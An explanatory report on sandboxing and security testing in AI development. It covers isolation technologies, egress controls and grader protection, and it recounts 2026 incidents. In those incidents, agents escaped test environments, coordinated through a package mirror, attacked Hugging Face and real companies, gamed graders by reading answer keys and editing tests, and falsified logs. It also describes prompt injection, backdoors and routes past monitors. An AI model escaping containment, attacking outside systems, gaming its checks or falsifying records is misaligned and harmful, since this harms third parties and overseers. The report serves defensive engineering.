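# Secure sandboxing and security testing of AI systems during development

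## What needs protecting while an AI system is being developed?

Secure sandboxing means running code, data or an AI agent inside an environment that limits what it can read, change or reach. Security testing means looking for ways a system can break its own security rules, ideally before an attacker exploits them or an accident exposes them. Both practices are older than modern AI. Web browsers have long sandboxed the pages they open, and software companies have long paid people to attack their products. AI developers need both unusually early because a model in training may already be running programs and installing software written by strangers, long before any customer uses it.

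An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that takes many steps towards a task. For example, a company might train a coding agent on tasks that each provide a code repository with a fault in it and a written description of the fault. The agent has to read the code, install the software packages that the project depends on, change some files and run tests. A program then grades the result. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system of this kind from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Each task consists of a problem statement, a prepared repository and a verifier, which runs code at the end and returns 1 for a fix that works and 0 for anything else. Across 3,699 attempts, the average time was about fifteen minutes, more than nine-tenths of it spent on the agent's own work.

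### The stages of development

The model behind the coding agent is trained on a large amount of text from public web pages, code repositories and manuals, and later on some examples that people write for the purpose. Some of this material may be private or licensed, so the developer has to keep it from leaking. The larger worry at the data-collection stage is that harmful data will get in. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses. Anyone who later takes over one of those addresses can change what the next downloader receives. If the publisher also issues a cryptographic hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes when the file does), the downloader can detect the change.

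During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training program reduces the error by adjusting the weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights has the model for most purposes. In a report for RAND, a US research organisation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how attackers might steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct lines of attack and five security levels, for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. RAND later extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a training run, and identified 44 lines of attack. RAND considers insights harder to protect than weights because they are not stored in one place. A training cluster also holds credentials, the passwords and access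 keys that let its machines fetch data and store results. Developers also bring in data and open-source libraries at this stage, and sometimes a ready-made model from another organisation.

During reinforcement learning, the coding agent starts to act in a training environment (a task, its tools and an automatic grader) that the developer provides. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The grader and the answer key, which for a coding task is a reference fix, now need protecting too. Training also involves far more untrusted material: software packages, commands the agent writes, and container images. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares its host's operating-system kernel, and an image is the bundle of files used to start a container. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a report on training software-engineering agents, describes infrastructure that manages more than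 25,000 images from multiple datasets.

Answer keys need protecting because they leak easily. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues found agents reading the repository's history, which can expose the fix, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%. Agents also edited the test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%, and downloaded the reference fix at a rate of 1.9%. This takes neither malice nor much skill, since agents are rewarded for passing tests and copying the answer passes them. The graders also applied the reference fix themselves at a rate of 2.5%, and in those cases the reward had nothing to do with the agent's work. The team now hides the history while the agent works, withholds the tests until grading and keeps the network rules in a separate process that the agent cannot alter. They do not claim that these defences stop every such shortcut. The effect on training is a bigger problem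 than the wrong scores, because training reinforces whatever the grader rewards, including cheating.

During evaluation, an evaluation harness gives the model its test tasks, runs its tool calls and scores the result. The developer has to protect the test questions, their answers and the accuracy of the score, since it may use the score to decide whether to sell the model. This stage also brings in benchmark code from outside and the model itself, sometimes with fewer restraints than any customer's version will have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company ran its cybersecurity evaluations without the full safeguards of its public products because it wanted to learn what the models could do.

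Before release, developers package the weights with configuration files and the software that serves the model to users. The released files should be the same ones that passed evaluation. Developers sign them so that users can check where they came from, and the signing keys need protection because anyone who stole them could pass off altered files as the originals. Serving libraries, conversion tools and plug-ins often come from third parties, and any of them can alter the product after the last test.

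### Four directions of harm

An outsider can break in and may want the model weights, the private data or just a credential that gives access to another system. RAND's work on weights addresses this kind of ordinary intrusion.

Code or an agent can also connect to systems outside its environment. Engineers call this outbound traffic egress. Blocking all of it would stop the coding agent from doing its job, because the agent needs to install packages. A common compromise is an allow-list, which permits traffic only to named destinations. OpenAI switched off internet access for some tasks and let its agents install software through a package service that it hosted internally. Those controls failed in July 2026, when models under evaluation reached the internet and another company's systems.

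Runs need protecting from one another, because a large developer has thousands going at once and they may share machines, storage and package caches. If notes from one run turn up in another, the score no longer measures one agent's work. A single process can also use so much of a shared machine's resources that it leaves too little for the others. OpenAI intended its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings, but separation costs money. Du and colleagues cap the processor time and memory of each sandbox but let sandboxes share one service that delivers image files, acknowledging that this gives up some isolation to save resources.

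Finally, datasets and weights files need protection from tampering. A poisoned dataset or an altered weights file can change the model itself, so the model can misbehave even if every sandbox works as intended.

One malicious package could involve all four. The coding agent installs it, its code sends a credential to an outside server, and an intruder uses the credential to enter the cluster, where they can reach other runs and the training data.

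### Security testing of conventional software

Testing starts from a specification, a statement of what the software must and must not do. For the network filter around the coding agent, the specification might be that a sandbox can fetch packages from the internal package server and reach nothing else. A property like this, which must always hold, is called a security invariant. A test also needs a test oracle, a way to determine whether an output is correct. The filter's oracle is easy to build because it only has to check whether a request to a forbidden address gets through.

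Static analysis examines source code without running it and flags risky patterns, such as a password written into a file. Fuzzing runs the program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Crashes are a convenient signal of a flaw because nobody has to work out the right answer for each input. In a penetration test, people with permission to attack the system try to break through it, often by combining small weaknesses that look harmless individually. When any of these methods finds a flaw, a developer writes a patch, a change to the code that removes it. The input that exposed the flaw then becomes a regression test, which the team reruns after every change in case the flaw returns.

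These methods all suit the filter because people wrote its code line by line. They prove less about the model behind the agent because it has no faulty line for a developer to correct, and nobody can specify its proper behaviour as exactly as the filter's.

### Attacks on the learned component

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written code. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on learned components by the type of system (predictive, such as an image classifier, or generative, such as a chatbot), the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong output, extract private information or, with generative systems, get round restrictions on misuse. The taxonomy leaves break-ins against the underlying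 platform to traditional cybersecurity, so a developer who relied on it alone would miss much of what security manuals cover.

An adversarial input is one that an attacker chooses in order to make a model err or break its rules. NIST uses a narrower term, "adversarial example", for a modified sample that makes a trained model misbehave once the model is in use. In a well-known case, altered images led classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

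Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text from an untrusted source can override what the application's designer wrote. NIST distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the user, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read later. For example, an attacker could plant instructions in a software package's documentation, and an agent that installs the package may follow them as if they came from its user. Indirect injection is the more pressing threat during development, since the model has few outside users but reads a lot of text from outside sources.

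Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what the trained model does. Model poisoning alters the model's parameters instead, for example by offering a doctored pre-trained model for others to build on. Either can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A coding agent with a backdoor might write sound code for months, until a certain phrase appears in a file. Retraining does not always remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning, and other research in which they survived additional safety training.

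These attacks overlap in practice. A page of package documentation can mislead an agent that reads it, and if a web crawler collects the page, it can also end up in the next model's training data.

### How containment became an engineering question

Among their mitigations, Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application around it so that bad output can do less harm. Research on AI containment reached a similar position, though for years it had centered on speculation about whether anyone could confine a machine far more intelligent than people. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) set out to make containment a cybersecurity problem, with a threat model and mechanisms concrete enough for others to check for vulnerabilities.

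Babcock and colleagues divided AI containment into seven subproblems: modelling the threat, balancing security against usability, choosing mechanisms, managing sensitive information, handling human error and manipulation, setting tripwires that shut a system down when it behaves oddly, and preventing one broken part from bringing down the whole. Usability shaped much of their approach, because researchers who find a container too restrictive will break something important to get round it. They therefore graded containment by what developers would tolerate. Light containment covers virtual machines (simulated computers with their own kernels), firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment adds modest burdens, such as independent supervision in real time or specialised hardware. Heavy containment might allow the system to answer only a few yes-or-no questions, which would make useful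 research difficult.

Every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. Physically disconnecting the system from the internet was not enough either, because it does not protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware from the system inside. They recommended intrusion detection and layers of dissimilar defences, so that a flaw in one layer would not compromise the others. Even with these defences, they regarded containment as a way to test and develop systems that are safe for other reasons, not as a long-term solution.

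Babcock and colleagues assumed in their threat model that a general AI would seek self-preservation and resources whatever goal its makers gave it. This assumption is disputable, and they acknowledged that it might be false, in which case it would still serve as an upper bound on the difficulty of containment. The practical case for containment does not depend on it, since the agents that read answers out of a repository's history were, as far as anyone can tell, only trying to pass a test.

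Sandboxes became routine because agents began to run code. A coding agent repeatedly runs commands that may well damage the files it works on, so every attempt needs a fresh environment. The system in *Kimi-Dev* supports more than 10,000 sandboxes at once and destroys each after use. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a capacity of tens of thousands, each in an isolated container. According to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), training for software-engineering agents mostly relies on large container images. It proposes replacing containers with a lighter way to separate each task's files, which needs about 100 MB of storage per environment.

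Containers and firewalls of this sort are light containment on the 2017 scale. These accounts discuss security, but they give at least as much attention to speed, storage and the number of simultaneous runs. A sandbox that a team chose mainly for speed may handle accidents well but hold up poorly against an agent that probes it for gaps.

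## How are development environments isolated?

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the machine that runs them. The most important part is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and handles every program's requests for files, memory and network connections. Programs make these requests through system calls, and a flaw in how the kernel handles a call can give a program access it shouldn't have. A sandbox's security therefore depends heavily on whether untrusted code uses the host's kernel, and on how much of that kernel it can reach.

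### The boundary around the code

The lightest boundary is a set of restrictions on an ordinary process. macOS has a mechanism for this called Seatbelt, and a tool called bubblewrap does a similar job on Linux. The rules might let a coding agent's commands write inside one project folder and block their network access. The commands still share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the whole machine. They can often read the host's files too, so a missing rule can expose a saved password. The restrictions add very little start-up time or memory, but they break some programs. For example, ZeroClaw is a tool for running agents, and its developers warn that older versions of git can fail under Seatbelt's file rules.

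Some developers rely instead on a list of forbidden commands, which is a poor substitute for isolation. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Developers who use an allow-list only have to name what the task needs, instead of anticipating every harmful command.

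A container goes further by combining several kernel features. These give its processes their own view of files, other processes and the network, cap their memory and processor time, and filter the system calls they can make. But every container on a machine still uses the same kernel. MITRE, a US research organisation, considers containers generally weaker than virtual machines because a kernel usually has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor. The program that starts the containers can also have flaws. Rashidi cites one, since patched, in runc, which many agent sandboxes use. The flaw let a specially made container reach the host's files. On a shared training machine, an escape like that could expose every other run.

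Microsoft does not consider Windows Server containers or Linux containers a robust security boundary, and it recommends hypervisor isolation when tenants sharing a machine may be hostile to one another. *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (raesene, 2022) discusses payment-card industry guidance that likewise suggests hypervisor isolation or a dedicated sandbox for high-risk work. Developers should treat a training run much like a hostile tenant, because it executes code that an agent has downloaded from strangers.

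Containers remain popular because they add little overhead and can run almost any Linux program. ZeroClaw's developers put the start-up time at 100 to 500 milliseconds when every command gets a fresh container. At that rate, an agent that ran 200 commands would spend 20 to 100 seconds waiting, which is noticeable in a fifteen-minute run. A team that uses one container for the whole run waits for start-up only once.

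gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. The host's kernel is still underneath, but the untrusted code can reach much less of it, so a flaw in gVisor alone would not normally hand an attacker the whole machine. Interception slows programs that make many system calls, and software that needs an unusual call may not run. Aqua Security, which sells container security software, adds that these containers still compete for the same machine's resources and so need separate limits.

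Users can easily assume that gVisor is on when it isn't. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, runs its tests on a platform called Hawk. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, Hawk's standard level uses gVisor for the container it creates by default. But if a task's author defines a container without naming a runtime, that container runs under plain runc unless the operator has chosen a different default runtime.

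A microVM has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel exposes only that sandbox. To reach the host, an attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the microVM's simulated devices. Firecracker, an open-source system that Amazon wrote for its cloud services, keeps the number of those devices small. Each microVM needs memory for its extra kernel and must boot it before work begins. Kata Containers, also open source, runs ordinary containers inside microVMs, so developers can often keep their existing images. Northflank, a cloud hosting company, uses Kata Containers as its main form of isolation.

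MicroVMs also help when a coding task involves building containers. If an ordinary container controls the host's Docker service, which creates containers, that can give the agent access to the host. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each agent in a microVM with its own Docker service. According to the University of Cambridge's guide to the product, the agent's build commands reach only that service, where the host's containers aren't visible.

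A full virtual machine simulates more of a computer's hardware than a microVM does. It can run a different operating system or stand in for one machine in a simulated company network, but it takes longer to boot and usually needs more memory. It isn't automatically safer, because simulating more devices takes more code, which could contain a flaw. With either type, a single hypervisor flaw could expose the host and the other virtual machines on it.

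Physically disconnecting a development environment removes its route to the internet. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers an isolated, disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust approach for particularly high-risk activities, according to the news site DIGIT. A break-out could still damage everything on the isolated network, but a mistaken firewall rule could not connect that network to the outside. Disconnection is less convenient, because developers have to run the model inside the environment and bring in every package beforehand. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has a setting for disconnected environments. The setting checks that every image a task needs is already present and stops before the first test if one is missing, according to AISI's *Sandboxing*.

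Developers have little basis for comparing the performance overhead of these boundaries. Rashidi found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. One design in the survey reportedly adds less than 30% overhead on most of the queries tested, and another reportedly saves and restores an agent's state in single-digit milliseconds. These figures measure different things on different workloads, so a team choosing between gVisor and microVMs has to time its own tasks on each.

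### What can leave the sandbox

A strong boundary does little good if the code inside can send data out over a permitted connection. In August 2026 the NCSC recommended denying connections by default where possible and using allow-lists or service-aware proxies for those a task needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A service-aware proxy is a program that relays network requests and examines what each one would do as well as its destination.

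These controls belong outside the sandbox, because code that gains administrator rights inside could switch off a filter running there. In METR's strictest Kata setting, the virtual machine has no network card. A small relay passes each connection to a proxy on the host, which checks the destination against the allow-list. Code that took over the virtual machine would still have no other route to the network.

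Default restrictions can also be lost when people change a configuration for unrelated reasons. When a task has no Docker configuration, Inspect generates one that gives the container no network access. A task author who supplies a custom configuration, perhaps just to raise the memory limit, replaces the generated one, and Docker's default allows outbound internet access. AISI therefore tells task authors to include the restriction in custom configurations.

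When a network allow-list lets sandboxed code reach a server, the code can also use the functions that server offers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an incident in which this led to a data leak. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that has to reach Anthropic's servers, which also accept file uploads from any Anthropic customer. A malicious file in a user's folder led Claude to upload other files from the folder to an attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because its destination was on the allow-list. Anthropic now uses a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

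Allowed services also have network connections of their own. METR warns that allowing a range of addresses gives access to anything the machines in that range relay traffic to, such as websites behind a shared load balancer. Package mirrors, which are local copies of public package collections, raise the same problem because many of them fetch missing packages from the internet on request. This gives the sandbox an indirect internet connection, which a flaw in the mirror could make direct. A developer can avoid this by filling the mirror through a separate job and giving the mirror itself no internet access, but runs will then fail whenever they need a package that nobody has added.

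Hawk's service-aware proxy permits read requests to hosts that the operator names exactly, so an agent can download a package but cannot send an ordinary upload request. Agents can copy a repository from GitHub but cannot push changes back. The proxy also blocks connections to private addresses, so a harmless-looking hostname cannot lead into the internal network. METR acknowledges that small amounts of data can still leave in the address or headers of a permitted request.

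These controls also break software. Java clients and SSH ignore the proxy settings, so they can't reach any of the named hosts, and web browsers can't open encrypted pages. The proxy doesn't support HTTP/2 or WebSockets, which many modern services use. In one of Hawk's virtual-machine designs, sending approved traffic through the host without a virtual network card takes another 128 MiB of memory and up to one more virtual processor per sandbox, which becomes significant across thousands of simultaneous runs.

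### Credentials, files and graders

Hawk keeps the keys for the model service outside the sandbox. A trusted process there, called the runner, makes every call to the model with a short-lived token. The agent's commands run in a container that has neither the token nor the address of the model service. If a task needs a private repository, the proxy can add the password after the request has left the sandbox, so the agent can use the repository through the routes the operator allows without ever holding a password that would work elsewhere.

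In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt that looked like routine work but instructed Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user. Keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't access them or blocking the outgoing connection would have prevented the theft.

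Some tasks need a credential inside the sandbox. Giving each run a credential that works only for that run's resources limits the damage from a leak, and the operator can revoke it without interrupting other runs. The Australian Signals Directorate, in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. Issuing and tracking these credentials requires a service that must itself be protected.

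An attack can spread out of the sandbox through shared files, even without a network connection. If an agent can write to a folder on the host, it might alter a configuration file so that the next run starts with more privileges. For this reason, Inspect's Docker sandboxes block writable host folders by default but permit read-only ones. NVIDIA recommends blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are, because they can trigger programs that run outside the sandbox. Copying the necessary files in is safer than sharing a folder, but copying a large repository for every run takes time and storage.

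Resource limits protect other runs from a process that hangs or uses too much memory or processor time. An example in AISI's documentation limits a container to one processor and half a gigabyte of memory, and sample settings from Xebia, a consultancy, also cap the number of processes at 100. A tight limit can make a task fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill. When a command in Inspect's built-in sandboxes produces more than 10 MB of output, Inspect keeps only the end and raises no error, so a grader that needs the full text may score an incomplete result.

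Destroying the sandbox after each run stops leftover files, background processes and planted instructions from reaching the next one. Inspect removes containers and their networks when a task ends, but an interrupted clean-up can leave them behind, and researchers sometimes keep a container to investigate a failure. Researchers need logs whether or not the container is kept, and should store them outside it, where the agent cannot edit them. Hawk records the destination and result of each request its proxy forwards, although METR warns that this log can lose records.

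A coding agent can usually read anything in its own container, so the grader and answer key need a separate environment. Hawk lets a task author put hidden tests in another container with no network access. The trusted evaluation harness can still reach that container through the system that manages it, and can therefore run the tests without giving the agent access to them.

However, disconnecting a container from the internet does not disconnect every tool the agent uses. In Inspect, tool and grader code runs in the main evaluation process, except for work it explicitly sends to the sandbox. A web-search tool therefore still has internet access when the agent's container has none, and checking only the container's settings would not reveal this.

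### Two documented designs

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three parts that a team can set separately. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation protects the machine that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls the model's contact with other systems. A model that can only call a calculator needs little host isolation because it cannot run programs. A coding agent needs much more host isolation, and a cybersecurity test may need a network of simulated targets with no connection to real ones.

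The toolkit offers Docker for simple setups and Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, for larger ones. For high-risk evaluations, it supports virtual machines managed with Proxmox. In all three cases, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so the agent has no direct access to the process that controls the test. The sandbox returns results to Inspect, and AISI says a future agent might use them to attack Inspect's own code.

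When AISI released the toolkit, it was mainly worried that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, though it was also increasingly testing whether they could escape. Host isolation cannot stop an agent from misusing a connection that its operators gave it. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its cyber evaluations used their internet access against real people in 2026, and that it has since tightened its controls.

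Anthropic's account concerns finished products, but the trade-offs are much the same in development. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers and keeps the files for only one session. The agent never touches the user's computer, so it can do little damage there, but it also has no lasting workspace. Before launch, Anthropic put most of its security effort into its own network settings and internal services, because other people had already tested gVisor heavily.

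Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs access to the developer's own files and tools. At first it asked permission for every write, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic worried that people had stopped reading them. The company then restricted the agent's processes to writing only in the workspace and blocked network access by default, which cut permission requests by 84%. Claude Code can still run a command outside these restrictions, and a tired user or a persuasive injected instruction may get it to do so.

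Claude Cowork's users may not know how to judge a command, so Anthropic chose a virtual machine with fixed boundaries. On the host, the virtual machine could access only the user's chosen folder and a Claude settings folder. The whole agent originally ran inside it, so the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's control program outside so that Claude could still respond when the virtual machine failed, but left code execution inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the file and network controls still apply to the code that the agent runs. It also moved locally installed tool connections outside. The virtual machine no longer contains these connections, so their security depends on administrators' judgement about which ones to allow.

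The virtual machine also hid Cowork's activity from endpoint detection software, which many companies install to monitor the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Cowork appeared to this software as a single process whose internal activity it could not inspect. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A laboratory that moves its training runs from containers to virtual machines could face the same problem. It can put a monitor inside the virtual machine, where a hostile process might tamper with it, or monitor only the traffic entering and leaving, and see less.

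Anthropic found that in all three products the established components worked but its own software around them failed. This is one company's experience, but it is relevant to METR's design because Hawk's elaborate proxy is also custom software. METR does not yet run an automatic escape test before a sensitive evaluation and tells operators to check the final configuration themselves.

### A sandbox for the coding agent

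Suppose the coding agent has to repair a Python project and needs packages to run its tests. A guide from AI Engineer recommends specifying a sandbox through enforceable claims rather than by naming a technology. An engineer can test the rule that the sandbox may reach only the package server, whereas "Use a microVM" doesn't specify what may leave it. The settings below are one reasonable choice, and the resource limits are only illustrative.

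| Layer | Setting | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code boundary | One microVM per run | A kernel flaw inside exposing the host or other runs | Memory for another kernel and a slower start than a container |
| Network | A proxy outside that permits only downloads from the internal mirror | Uploads and connections to any other system | Failures in tools that ignore proxy settings |
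| Package mirror | Approved versions, with no internet access of its own | Unexpected changes to a package, and use of the mirror as a way out | Storage, upkeep and missing packages |
| Credentials | None inside; the proxy adds the mirror's key for this run | Theft of a reusable key | A service to issue keys and rules for each private source |
| Files | A copy of the repository without its history, and no writable host folders | Changes to the host and copying of the old fix | Copying time, and no history for honest debugging |
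| Resources | Two processors, 4 GB of memory and one hour | One run starving the others | Failure of some large but legitimate builds |
| Grading | A fresh microVM with no network, which receives only the agent's changes | The agent reading or editing the hidden tests | A second start-up for every run |
| Disposal and logs | Destruction after the run, with network logs kept outside | Leftovers in the next run and deletion of the evidence | Log storage and extra work when something needs debugging |

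Not every task justifies all of these controls. A team with trusted repositories and short runs might choose gVisor over a microVM to save memory, if the project's tests still work. Leaving out the network controls would be much harder to justify, because they also limit the damage if the code boundary fails. A microVM is worth the extra memory when a developer has removed the model's safeguards and asked it to attack software. Depending on what the model can do, a disconnected network may be the better choice for such a test.

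If the agent installs a malicious package from the mirror, the package's code can run, but there are no reusable credentials for it to steal and it cannot contact its author's server. It may crash or corrupt the microVM, which the developer will destroy anyway. It can also interfere with the agent's work, and because the agent's changes leave the sandbox, the grading system should treat them as untrusted code.

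The package could also affect grading. If the hidden tests need it, its code runs alongside them and could make a failed test look like a pass. Grading with only the project's original packages prevents this for newly added packages, but it also rejects some legitimate fixes that need a new one.

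## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

In 2026 several organisations disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked computer systems outside the test. OpenAI's agents escaped through an internal package service and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes attacks by Claude models on three real organisations, from test environments that Anthropic believed were offline. AISI also had a case in July, in a test it had deliberately connected to the internet, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). The models in all of these tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the public products.

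| Case | Intended boundary | Actual boundary | Time to detection | Harm | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | No direct internet access, packages from an internal service, and no contact between agents | The package service could reach the internet, and agents could leave messages in it | 9 days from the first break-in at Hugging Face; 23 days from an alert on 27 June | Agents ran code on 41 production workers and took credentials and four private code repositories | Virtual-machine sandboxes, two network layers, removal of the service, faster shutdown |
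| Anthropic and Irregular, from January | A simulated network with no internet access | Open internet access | About three months for the oldest incident in the July report; about seven for one found later | Agents took credentials and data, and a malicious package ran on 15 real systems | Checks before every test, live monitoring, and rules for outside testers |
| AISI, July, as reported by Infobae | Internet access, with a simulated network as the only target | Nothing stopped attacks on other targets | No more than ten days | Unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, including an attempt to deceive a software maintainer | AISI notified GitHub, helped to remove the traces and tightened its controls |

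### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's internal package service was Artifactory, a JFrog server that, like many package mirrors, could fetch files from outside. Many workloads shared one credential for it, and it did little to hide one user's activity from another. As a result, the one service that agents had to reach connected them to each other and, through its flaws, to the internet.

Agents were writing files to the server by 20 April, which OpenAI had not intended. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking whether any other agent had a file it needed, and others soon began leaving notes too. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time.

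On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and saw that agents were using the package server to pass messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before. The agents overloaded the server, which failed on 4 July, and responders discovered how far the intrusion had gone only after that failure. They took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the functions known to be vulnerable. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through another flaw in the rebuilt server.

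Between 11 and 13 July, agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure by combining credentials that its users had accidentally published with flaws in its own systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the intrusion to the agents on 20 July, while investigating an attack by agents on its own infrastructure. Its staff found credentials belonging to Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored on an outside service.

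The nine days in the table measure only how long OpenAI took to recognise the attack on Hugging Face. Some of its staff had seen agents getting onto the internet about eight weeks before 20 July.

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment. High-risk or untrusted model code now has to run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with separate network controls at the sandbox and around the cluster. OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company by agent or type of task. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, they would have been expected to pause the activity after the June alert, which was accurate.

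OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which examines a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote down their plans. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident closely, and the claim is only that staff would have been alerted, not that they would have stopped the run. In June, staff had an accurate warning two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

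### METR's findings

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of the work. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with that coordinator.

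According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their scorer worked. Each agent had to produce a "flag", a secret string that proves a successful attack, and within hours they had worked out how to generate flags without doing the tasks. They did not submit these flags because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. OpenAI's own account puts more weight on a search for solutions. If METR is right, locking up the answer key would not have removed the agents' main motive for the attack.

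Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The METR team did not see OpenAI's report before publishing and did not try to confirm its claims, so the two accounts have not been reconciled.

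The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training. The investigation also didn't cover the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure or the planned repairs. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and say these agents were often unreliable. The investigation provides good evidence of how the agents being investigated cooperated, but it can't establish whether the repairs work.

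### OpenAI's second failure and the end of its pause

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August. In September, one of the company's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October.

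During this pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that they succeeded. The agents used misconfigured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would detect.

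METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses on 22 October, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Not all of these cases were necessarily break-ins, but the number makes it hard to treat the Hugging Face incident as an isolated event.

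### Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic's agents could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment. They were working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a flag. The exercises were supplied by Irregular, which builds security tests for AI developers. Anthropic had told the agents in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines were online because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

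In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it was available for about an hour. The model used credentials from a system that ran the package to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

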